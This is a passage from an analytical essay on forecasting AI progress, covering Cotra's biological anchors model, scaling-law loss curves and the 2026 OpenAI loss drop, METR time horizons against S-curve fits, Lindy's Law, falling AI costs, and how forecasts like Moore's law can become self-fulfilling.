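Even the volunteers' scores are hard to interpret. One volunteer marked "intelligent roads are in use" false and "local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" true, so a correct but obvious statement offset a daring one that failed. Nobody scored a rival futurist from 1999 for comparison. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was well above chance for such specific claims. Still, someone who had planned a business around these predictions would have been wrong more often than right. Many of the misses concerned what people would wear, buy or use, which a chart of computer prices cannot show.

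### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra turned the comparison with brains into a probability model. Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The "biological anchors" report concerned the computation needed to train an AI, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked what it would take to run one. In outline, the model has four steps:

1. Guess how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
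2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly the largest training runs will grow, as chips get cheaper and companies spend more.
4. Find the year when the largest run becomes big enough.

The guesses in the first step were called anchors. Some started from the brain's computing power and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability for every year, with a median of about 2053.

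In his February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asks why the Bio Anchors forecast now looks too late. The strange anchors mattered little, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans hours or days ahead, barely changes the result. Cotra also came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, which meant foreseeing the boom in data centres.

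The model was wrong about algorithmic progress. Using a 2025 review by John Crox, Alexander compares what Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected with Epoch AI's estimates of what happened. GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train, and Alexander describes the gap to be crossed as twelve orders of magnitude. The last two rows of the table below apply each growth rate to that gap.

| | Expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
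|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Combined yearly growth | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Date, counting from 2020 | 2042 | 2032 |

This is cruder than Cotra's model, which allowed for many possible requirements and did not assume constant growth forever, so the first date is earlier than 2053. But it shows the size of the error. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms moves the date from 2042 to 2033. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

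Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That amount had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow, popular benchmark, and so assumed a slower rate, equivalent to halving about every 32 months. Epoch's estimate implies halving in under eight months. If Cotra had used the published 16 months, the simple calculation above would have given 2038.

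Cotra said that this was the part of the model that had received the least research. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised this at the time, arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later added that the model treated such inputs as fixed numbers when it should have given them ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

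Alexander calls the history encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs gives a forecast that would have looked prescient. This is a little generous, since nobody has yet built the AI whose arrival the model was meant to predict, and Alexander can only compare the corrected forecast with what forecasters currently believe. The growth rates have been tested against data, but the figure of twelve orders of magnitude has not. If the true number were eighteen, the corrected calculation would give 2037 or 2038.

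### "The trick that never works"

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), himself part of the safety community, attacks the whole approach as "the trick that never works" because brains and computers use their resources so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

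According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make Cotra's calculation obsolete, arguing that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner. By early 2026 no new method had done this, though reasoning models had changed the slope of some trends. Yudkowsky was therefore right that her median forecast was too late, but mostly not because of a new method.

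In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman, another researcher, defended forecasts based on computation. He argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so it made sense to model the input that had changed most. Others thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec as predicting human-level AI by 2010, when *Mind Children* had predicted only that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for it by then.

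Paul Christiano, also commenting, described some chess tests that help explain Cotra's error. With modern software, a player could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware reduced the cost far more, by a factor of well over 1,000. But software matters much more for playing at the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it even on bigger machines. AlexNet was also an old standard, so measuring how little computation was needed to match it understated the contribution of better algorithms at the frontier.

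### Does the ancestry discredit the forecasts?

Singularitarianism is one of seven futurist ideologies that Gebru and Torres trace back to eugenics and call the TESCREAL bundle. The others are transhumanism, Extropianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and most of them are concerned with enhancing humans or securing a vast future. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that these movements also share prominent members and a belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse.

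The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a historical link between singularity forecasts and AI safety. He announced Moravec's 1998 paper on a mailing list as part of the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033. He later wrote *Superintelligence*, which the imagined student in Ahmed and colleagues' study reads on the way into AI safety.

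Gebru and Torres mainly use this history to explain why people want to build AGI and to argue that a system with no defined purpose cannot be made safe. Neither point is about when AI will reach a given ability. Thelot goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, which finds similarities between AI warnings and religious stories of the end times, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But a warning can resemble a religious story and still be correct, so people would need to check the warning itself.

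The roots of today's AI forecasts in singularity forecasting could still matter if they biased the dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's hope of talking to a computer re-creation of his father, and that hope may make someone too ready to believe in an early date. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s and Kurzweil's for 2019 were too early, but Cotra's, which belongs to the same tradition, now looks too late. Correcting a bias requires knowing its direction, so this history gives no reason to move today's dates either way.

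The ancestry of these forecasts is better evidence about how much weight to give their agreement. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed a well-known collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups, one of them a tight-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Forecasts from people who read the same essays and socialize together are not independent, so their agreement should count for less. This also weakens Alexander's observation that the corrected model agrees with current opinion, since many of the people who hold that opinion formed it under the model's influence.

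The expectation is older than any of these movements, and not only singularitarians have held it. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed wrongly in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, which also proved wrong.

Today's forecasters still use a logarithmic axis and expect very powerful AI, and some of them also made the earlier singularity forecasts, but they now measure different things. All the forecasts in this table have years on the horizontal axis.

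| Forecast | Vertical axis | Point of comparison with people | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Instructions per second for $1,000 | 100 trillion, scaled up from the retina | About 20 to 30 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | 20,000 trillion per brain, from counting connections | 22 years for one brain, 48 for all |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest affordable training run, adjusted for algorithms | Weighted guesses from brains and evolution | About 33 years to the median |
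| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | Length of task a model completes half the time | A working month | 3 to 6 years |

The first three forecasts did not chart any AI ability, so they could have been right about every quantity they charted and still wrong about AI. METR tests whether models can complete tasks, though its tasks are a narrow sample. It also publishes uncertainty intervals, which Moravec and Kurzweil did not give for their dates, and its forecast can soon be checked. Yudkowsky's objection to comparing computers with brains therefore doesn't apply to METR's chart, but Nordmann's objection to inferring a changed world from a rising number still does.

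Kurzweil's feedback loop also appears in forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development. Kurzweil had no measurement of how strongly better computers speed up the design of the next ones, so he had to assume it. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure something similar for AI, though its estimate covers a wide range.

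## Rapid progress or diminishing returns

Moravec and Kurzweil could chart how much computation people could buy, but they had to guess what AI would do with it. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI replaced part of that guesswork with measurement. Their paper, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", gives a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computation for training. Both people who expect rapid progress and people who expect diminishing returns cite this formula.

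### One formula, two readings

The OpenAI researchers measured error as "loss", which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they divided the computation efficiently between bigger models and more text, loss followed a power law:

L = L₀ · (C/C₀)^(−0.05)

Here C is the training computation and L₀ is the loss at some starting amount C₀. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. The last column of the table assumes training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its pace since the early 2010s.

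| Computation | Loss remaining | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 1.5 years |
| 100 times | 79% | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 4.6 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 9.2 years |

Sam Altman gave the optimistic reading in a February 2025 blog post. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, so a company can spend as much as it likes and get "continuous and predictable gains".

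The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, an essay for the London Review of Books, quotes this passage and focuses on the word "log". A logarithm rises ever more slowly, so each extra dollar buys less than the one before. The table supports MacKenzie's point. Going from 1 unit of computation to 10 takes 9 more units and removes 11 percentage points of the loss. Going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more units and removes 10 points, so each added unit removes about an eleventh as much.

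Both read the formula correctly. Altman is thinking about the gain from each multiplication of resources, and MacKenzie about the gain from each addition. If computation keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, loss falls by about 7 percent every year, and each year's 7 percent takes 4.5 times as much computation as the last. (Altman's logarithm is slightly too generous if intelligence means low loss, because it gives the same gain for every tenfold increase, while the formula gives 11 points, then 10, then 9. Over the few tenfold increases that anyone can afford, this hardly matters.)

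Whether 7 percent is a good return depends on how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities and how much the computation costs, neither of which is in the formula.

### What a lower loss is worth

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The model's overall loss, which AI researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average over every token in a long text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. If the probability is one half, the loss is 0.69.

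Small cuts in loss can matter more than they seem to, because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. If loss falls by 0.1, the model becomes about 22,000 times more likely to produce a typical 100-token passage exactly as written. That figure doesn't measure how often the model succeeds at a task, since a program can be written correctly in many ways, and a model that predicts 99 lines well can still get a crucial line wrong.

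A model could have infinite loss and still be extremely capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would be infinite.

Another weakness of the million-fold figure is that loss can fall to zero in the 2020 formula. Real text is partly unpredictable, since even a perfect model can't be sure whether a writer will say they like chocolate or cheese. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a minimum loss, which was 1.69 for their text. By this formula, their own model Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94, which no amount of computation could have halved.

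The part of the loss above the floor shrinks much faster, however. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, halving it takes about 90 times the computation, or three years of growth at 4.5-fold a year. One can therefore describe the returns as half the error for a million times the computation, or as half the avoidable error for 90 times. The second description sounds far better, but it depends on a floor that nobody can observe directly. According to Larsen and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

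#### The 2026 drop

Until late 2026, outsiders could not follow loss at the leading companies. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released loss figures for the company's base models (models before reinforcement learning) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 of these models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

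Steady growth in computation can't produce that bend. On any power law with a fixed exponent, computation (adjusted for better algorithms) would have to grow as much in one year as it previously had in seven. So either OpenAI found much better methods or something had been holding it back.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know this, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supplies a fact that fits, which is that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to November 2026, Cotra and colleagues' two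 lines give a fall of about 0.05 a year. That is roughly double the earlier pace rather than seven times it, and if gw is right, the slope should ease once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Anthropic's data offer a partial check on gw's explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling beforehand. This favours gw's explanation, because a company with no backlog should show a smaller jump. But Anthropic seems to have sped up too, which suggests that catching up is not the full explanation.

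Measurement problems may also explain part of the bend. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact, and notes OpenAI's admission that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse, which would hide some progress in 2024 and make the early part of the curve too flat. This wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later.

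#### Abilities moved at other times

Abilities did not follow the loss curve, which is a problem for both readings. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of recent progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't measure.

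In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one by METR shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long answer. On this view, a model can get better at working through a problem step by step without predicting text any better. This is a hypothesis from a research note, a format METR says it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

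Someone who saw only OpenAI's loss curve at the end of 2025 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, even though capability scores had recently begun rising more than twice as fast. A year later, they would have seen a sevenfold speed-up in the curve, with no matching change in capability scores. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the curve, that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This counts against MacKenzie's inference that diminishing returns in the formula lead to disappointing products, and equally against expecting abilities to speed up because the loss curve did in 2026.

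Even a direct measure of ability can be read as showing either rapid progress or diminishing returns. Epoch's index rises linearly, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially, and the index closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon. The index gains 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every 131 days, so each doubling of task length corresponds to about 5 points. Forecasters can therefore describe the same year of progress as another 14-point gain or as a sevenfold increase in the length of tasks models can do.

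### What the computation costs

MacKenzie's essay describes how a developer is building a gas-fired power station on the site of an old coal plant near Homer City, Pennsylvania, to supply data centres. It will generate 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than Scotland's peak winter demand. MacKenzie suggests that companies accept diminishing returns because they think the winner will take the whole market, or because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to something qualitatively new.

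Falling prices are the best evidence for the optimistic reading. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

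The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. If an AI can do a job worth $1 to an employer but initially costs $30 each time, it becomes worth using within about ten months at the early rate.

None of this contradicts MacKenzie, because these are the costs of running a model that matches an old score, while diminishing returns apply to training a better one. A company that wants to be first can face higher costs every year, while everyone willing to wait a year gets the same performance cheaply. This is bad for the company's investors if rivals copy it quickly, and it offers little reassurance to someone who worries about what cheap AI will do.

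Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two good objections. One, from Nils Lehr, is that companies may be selling AI at a loss, with investors covering the difference. If companies always charged half of what an answer cost them, the cost would reach any given level about three months after the price did, but both would fall at the same rate. The price trend would exaggerate how fast costs are falling only if subsidies kept growing relative to the price.

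A commenter called Mira makes the stronger objection, that useful work also needs retries, checking, and a person to approve the result. Suppose a task costs $5 in computation and $5 in a reviewer's time. If the price of computation falls 13-fold, the total drops from $10 to $5.38, and a second 13-fold fall saves only another 35 cents. For work like this, returns diminish quickly until AI can do the checking as well.

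Better algorithms also reduce the spending needed to reach a given loss, an effect the 2020 formula leaves out because it describes fixed methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, collects three estimates of the efficiency gain, ranging from about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods also triple efficiency each year, the million-fold increase takes 5.3 years instead of 9.2. The formula still implies diminishing returns, but companies reach a given loss sooner without buying more chips.

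### Exponential or S-curve?

A trend heading for a ceiling looks exponential at first, as Modis argued against Kurzweil. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is α(1 − X/M), where X is the present level, M is the ceiling and α is the initial rate, so the rate falls only in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The table shows this for a trend that initially doubles every 131 days.

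| Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time at that point | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 days | 100-fold |
| 10% | 146 days | 10-fold |
| 25% | 175 days | 4-fold |
| 50% | 262 days | 2-fold |

At 10 percent of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened by only 15 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, so its data could not have revealed the change. Yet if a five-hour time horizon were 10 percent of the ceiling, models would never get past 50 hours.

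#### The Wharton forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's trend might already be flattening. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up in absolute terms, fell on 6 June 2025.

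An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models in June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve had to level off at three to four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, had already passed that level when AXRP quoted its horizon in early January, a month before the paper's date. Its interval was wide enough that its true horizon could still have been below the S-curve's ceiling, but the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, was above it.

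The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the data used to fit it, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits the horizon's logarithm. On their measure, a 20 percent error gives a squared error of 1,024 for a 160-minute horizon but only 0.64 for a 4-minute one. A curve could put GPT-2's horizon at a thousandth of METR's two seconds while barely increasing its mean squared error.

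The fit depended almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line. Fitting the logarithm of the horizons seems better, because errors in METR's horizons are better described as factors than as minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which overall capability is the product of a base model's ability and its reasoning ability, each following an S-curve. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens, so a smooth trend may depend on a supply of new breakthroughs. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of technologies, though the next breakthrough is not guaranteed.

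In the simplified version used for the proof, though, the growth rate can only fall, because every component is growing from the start and then slows. But METR's doubling times have become shorter. The version fitted to the data can speed up when reasoning arrives, but it implies a marked slowdown around mid-2026, and none had appeared in METR's November update.

Ge and colleagues aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They said they did not intend a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. As the table above shows, they were right that 15 points cannot rule out a ceiling just beyond the data. But the conference version of the paper, *Position* (2026), has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed. The models released after the first version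 are strong evidence against the abstract's claim.

#### Trends can bend upwards too

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at capability scores company by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The combined trend line steepened when OpenAI sped up because OpenAI led the field at the time. On this account, each company has sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

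This matters for forecasting whether progress will keep accelerating. If a change of method doubled each company's pace once, the latest acceleration gives no reason to expect another. People who attribute Anthropic's jump to AI help with its research would expect further jumps. Both explanations fit a single acceleration in each company's scores, so a second clear one at OpenAI or Anthropic would be much more informative than another year at the present pace.

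### How long do trends last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander gave the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). The runners-up are forecasters who kept predicting that solar power growth was about to level off, and United Nations demographers who kept predicting the same for falling birth rates. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but objects to assuming that it will flatten now.

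Alexander thinks the best way to date the end of a trend is to understand what drives it, as epidemiologists do with an epidemic. For a trend that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's Law, which says that it will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that it ends within seven years is 50 percent.

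The formula follows from one assumption, that people come across the trend at a random moment in its life. If R is the time remaining, the share of its life already over is T/(T + R), which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t years when this share is above T/(T + t), and the probability of that is 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same reasoning in 1993. He had tried it on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. The formula gives a 71 percent chance that the Wall would fall within 20 years, and it fell in 1989.

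One success proves little, and the rule has some odd consequences. It gives a healthy 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. Nobody would apply it there, because people know how long people live. (Alexander also says that a process lasts as long again "on average". That is true of the median, but the mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of an enormously long life.)

#### Which trend, and since when?

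The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The table applies the formula, as of May 2026, to four trends that people extrapolate to forecast AI.

| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation, since 1900 | 126 years | 2% | 4% |
| Deep learning, since 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| Large language models, since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
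| The faster pace of reasoning models, since September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | 75% |

These numbers don't contradict one another because they describe different trends. But a forecaster who extends the steep line that began in 2024 can't use the odds that the shallower line from 2019 will continue. Alexander's wording supports the last row. He says the median time until a mysterious trend "changes shape" should equal the time since its last change, and on most of Epoch AI's measures the last change came with reasoning models. By that formula, the slope is slightly more likely than not to change within two years.

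Alexander's 22 percent is the chance that the trend changes in either direction. The slope increased in 2024, and a forecaster who counts that as the end of the old trend should expect some future trends to end in acceleration too. The figure is the chance that AI progress stalls only if one assumes that every change is a slowdown.

#### Do people arrive at random?

People rarely discover a trend at a random point while it lasts. METR's chart became famous because horizons were growing fast, just as people hear about a share price after it has risen sharply. Trends have less time left than the formula implies if people tend to notice them late, and more if they tend to notice them early. Nobody has shown which is true of AI, and Alexander himself wonders what the assumed distribution could mean in that case.

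Alexander's examples can't settle it either, because he picked trends that outlasted the people who predicted their end. He does mention one trend that stopped, the aircraft speed record, which rose as jets replaced propellers and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. In 1970, counting from the Wright brothers, the formula would have given about an 8 percent chance that the trend would end within six years. The last record came in 1976. An 8 percent event isn't remarkable, but one could compile an opposing list of such cases.

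A fair test would need a list of trends that somebody chose without knowing how they turned out. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did something similar in 2016 for the costs of 53 technologies. They repeatedly took the data up to some past year, extended the trend and compared it with what happened next. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, and they could predict that growth fairly well. This supports extending trends with a margin of error that widens every year. It doesn't test Alexander's formula, because in their model costs can stray from a trend but the trend never ends.

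The strongest reason not to rely on the formula is that forecasters know quite a lot about what drives AI progress. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as that of computation, which implies that computation gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If training computation keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, spending on the largest training run has to triple every year. In seven years, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to about $2 trillion. Under the formula, the trend has an even chance of lasting that long, but Alexander reports that forecasters who study data centres expect the current rate of scaling to continue for only "another few years". Better algorithms could keep abilities rising after that, but the trend's age doesn't help predict whether researchers will find them.

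## Do forecasts bring about what they predict?

AI companies can keep tripling their spending on computation every year only while they and their investors expect it to pay off. Forecasts of rapid progress encourage that expectation, so some of the progress may happen because people believed the forecasts. Social scientists call this effect performativity and have studied it in financial markets and the chip industry.

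### An engine, not a camera

The philosopher J. L. Austin used the word "performative" for sentences that perform an action rather than report one, such as "I do" at a wedding. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) applied the idea to economics and argued that theories of finance had changed the markets they were supposed to describe.

MacKenzie distinguished several grades of performativity, which Mäki (2013) quotes and criticises in *Performativity*. The table pairs each grade with an invented example.

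| Grade | What happens | Example using METR's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People use the theory | An investor checks the chart before a meeting |
| Effective | Using it changes something | The investor puts more money into data centres |
| Barnesian (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) | Using it makes the world more like the theory | The extra computation keeps new models on the trend line |
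| Counterperformative | Using it makes the world less like the theory | The chart alarms a government, which restricts training, and models fall below the line |

MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options. A common kind of option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. When an options exchange opened in Chicago on 26 April 1973, options there cost 30 to 40 percent more than the model implied. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, the trader Mathew Gladstein phoned Myron Scholes in a panic to say the model was a joke. Scholes checked and stood by it, so Gladstein asked for more money to sell the overpriced options.

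Sales like these push prices down towards those the model predicts. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the model came to fit market prices because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that suited its assumptions.

Use of the model later helped to make it wrong. Some investors used it to limit their losses by selling shares as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, such selling added to a crash in which American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day, a drop that was almost impossible under the model's assumptions.

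Mäki objects to calling such effects "performative", because saying "I promise" is itself the promise, whereas publishing a formula affects prices only if people learn it, trust it and trade on it. MacKenzie and Bamford agree that the effects are causal and involve "no mathematical fiat".

The concession sets a standard of proof. Anyone who says that a forecast fulfilled itself should be able to name the people who acted on it and give a reason to think they would otherwise have acted differently. It is much harder to show that people made a forecast truer than to show that they used it. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review that MacKenzie co-wrote, covers more than 6,700 publications and warns of "excessive reliance" on the concept.

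### How Moore's law became a target

The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives worldwide. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, largely agrees about the later decades but not about the early history.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew a five-point graph of the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. That number had doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast proved quite accurate, but probably not because the industry was aiming at it. Moore told Mollick that he didn't "think anybody was planning their business around" even the revised forecast of 1975.

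Some of the accuracy of Moore's law came from revising it. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. He expected a new kind of memory chip to use space so efficiently that clever design could add little more. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once to the rate Moore had predicted for 1980.

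Moore also left the years 1965 to 1968 blank on the graph because few chips then came close to what factories could make. Robert Noyce, Intel's co-founder, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, so readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

Competition from Japan then made it hard for companies to depart from the pace. In the late 1970s, American companies tried to build the 64K generation of memory chips with techniques meant for the next generation, and ran into delays. Earlier, such delays would have held up the whole generation, but Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals. Memory chips got cheaper to make as production grew, so latecomers faced high costs and falling prices. A company could lose by moving too slowly or by trying to jump ahead.

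Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, which had to be ready when its next chips were. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Moore and close associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry. They also set up national and later international roadmaps of what chipmakers would need from suppliers and when. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study expectations about technology, had described the general pattern in 1998, in which a promise becomes a requirement once enough people share it, and each company works to meet it because it expects the others to.

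In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years because research effort grew. With only the early 1970s level of effort, a doubling at the new level of difficulty would have taken about 36 years.

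This fits the idea of a target, but it doesn't prove that belief in the law produced the effort. Growing chip sales also gave companies the money and a reason to do more research. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* reports a stronger version of this objection from Walden Rhines, a chip industry executive, who attributes Moore's law to a learning curve, on which costs fall as total production rises. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have also become much cheaper without a Moore's law. On this view, Soviet engineers cut off from the West would have found a similar curve, though perhaps at a different pace. A roadmap could still have changed the pace, so both accounts may be right.

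A target also fails if physics does not allow it. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected clock speeds of about 29 gigahertz by 2016. The industry wanted faster clocks as much as smaller transistors, but faster chips got too hot. Ordinary processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

### Trends that people hold steady

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* starts with air pollution, which was already falling before America's clean air legislation and kept falling at about the same rate afterwards. Some people concluded that the legislation had made no difference. Alexander compares this with Moore's law. No single invention, not even a major advance in printing circuits with ultraviolet lasers, left a visible bump on the graph of transistor counts, yet together these inventions must have caused the whole trend.

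Alexander answers that the chip industry behaved like a control system, such as a thermostat. Companies could ease off elsewhere when one part of chipmaking advanced quickly, and they put more resources into any part that got stuck. An invention would then reduce effort or cost rather than cause a jump in the number of transistors.

The same could be true of air pollution. Alexander suggests that voters may insist on slightly cleaner air every year, in which case the clean air legislation was one of the tools that kept the trend going. The example turned out to be a poor one. A reader pointed out that the graph marked a 1990 amendment that had not changed the pollution limits, which dated from the 1970s.

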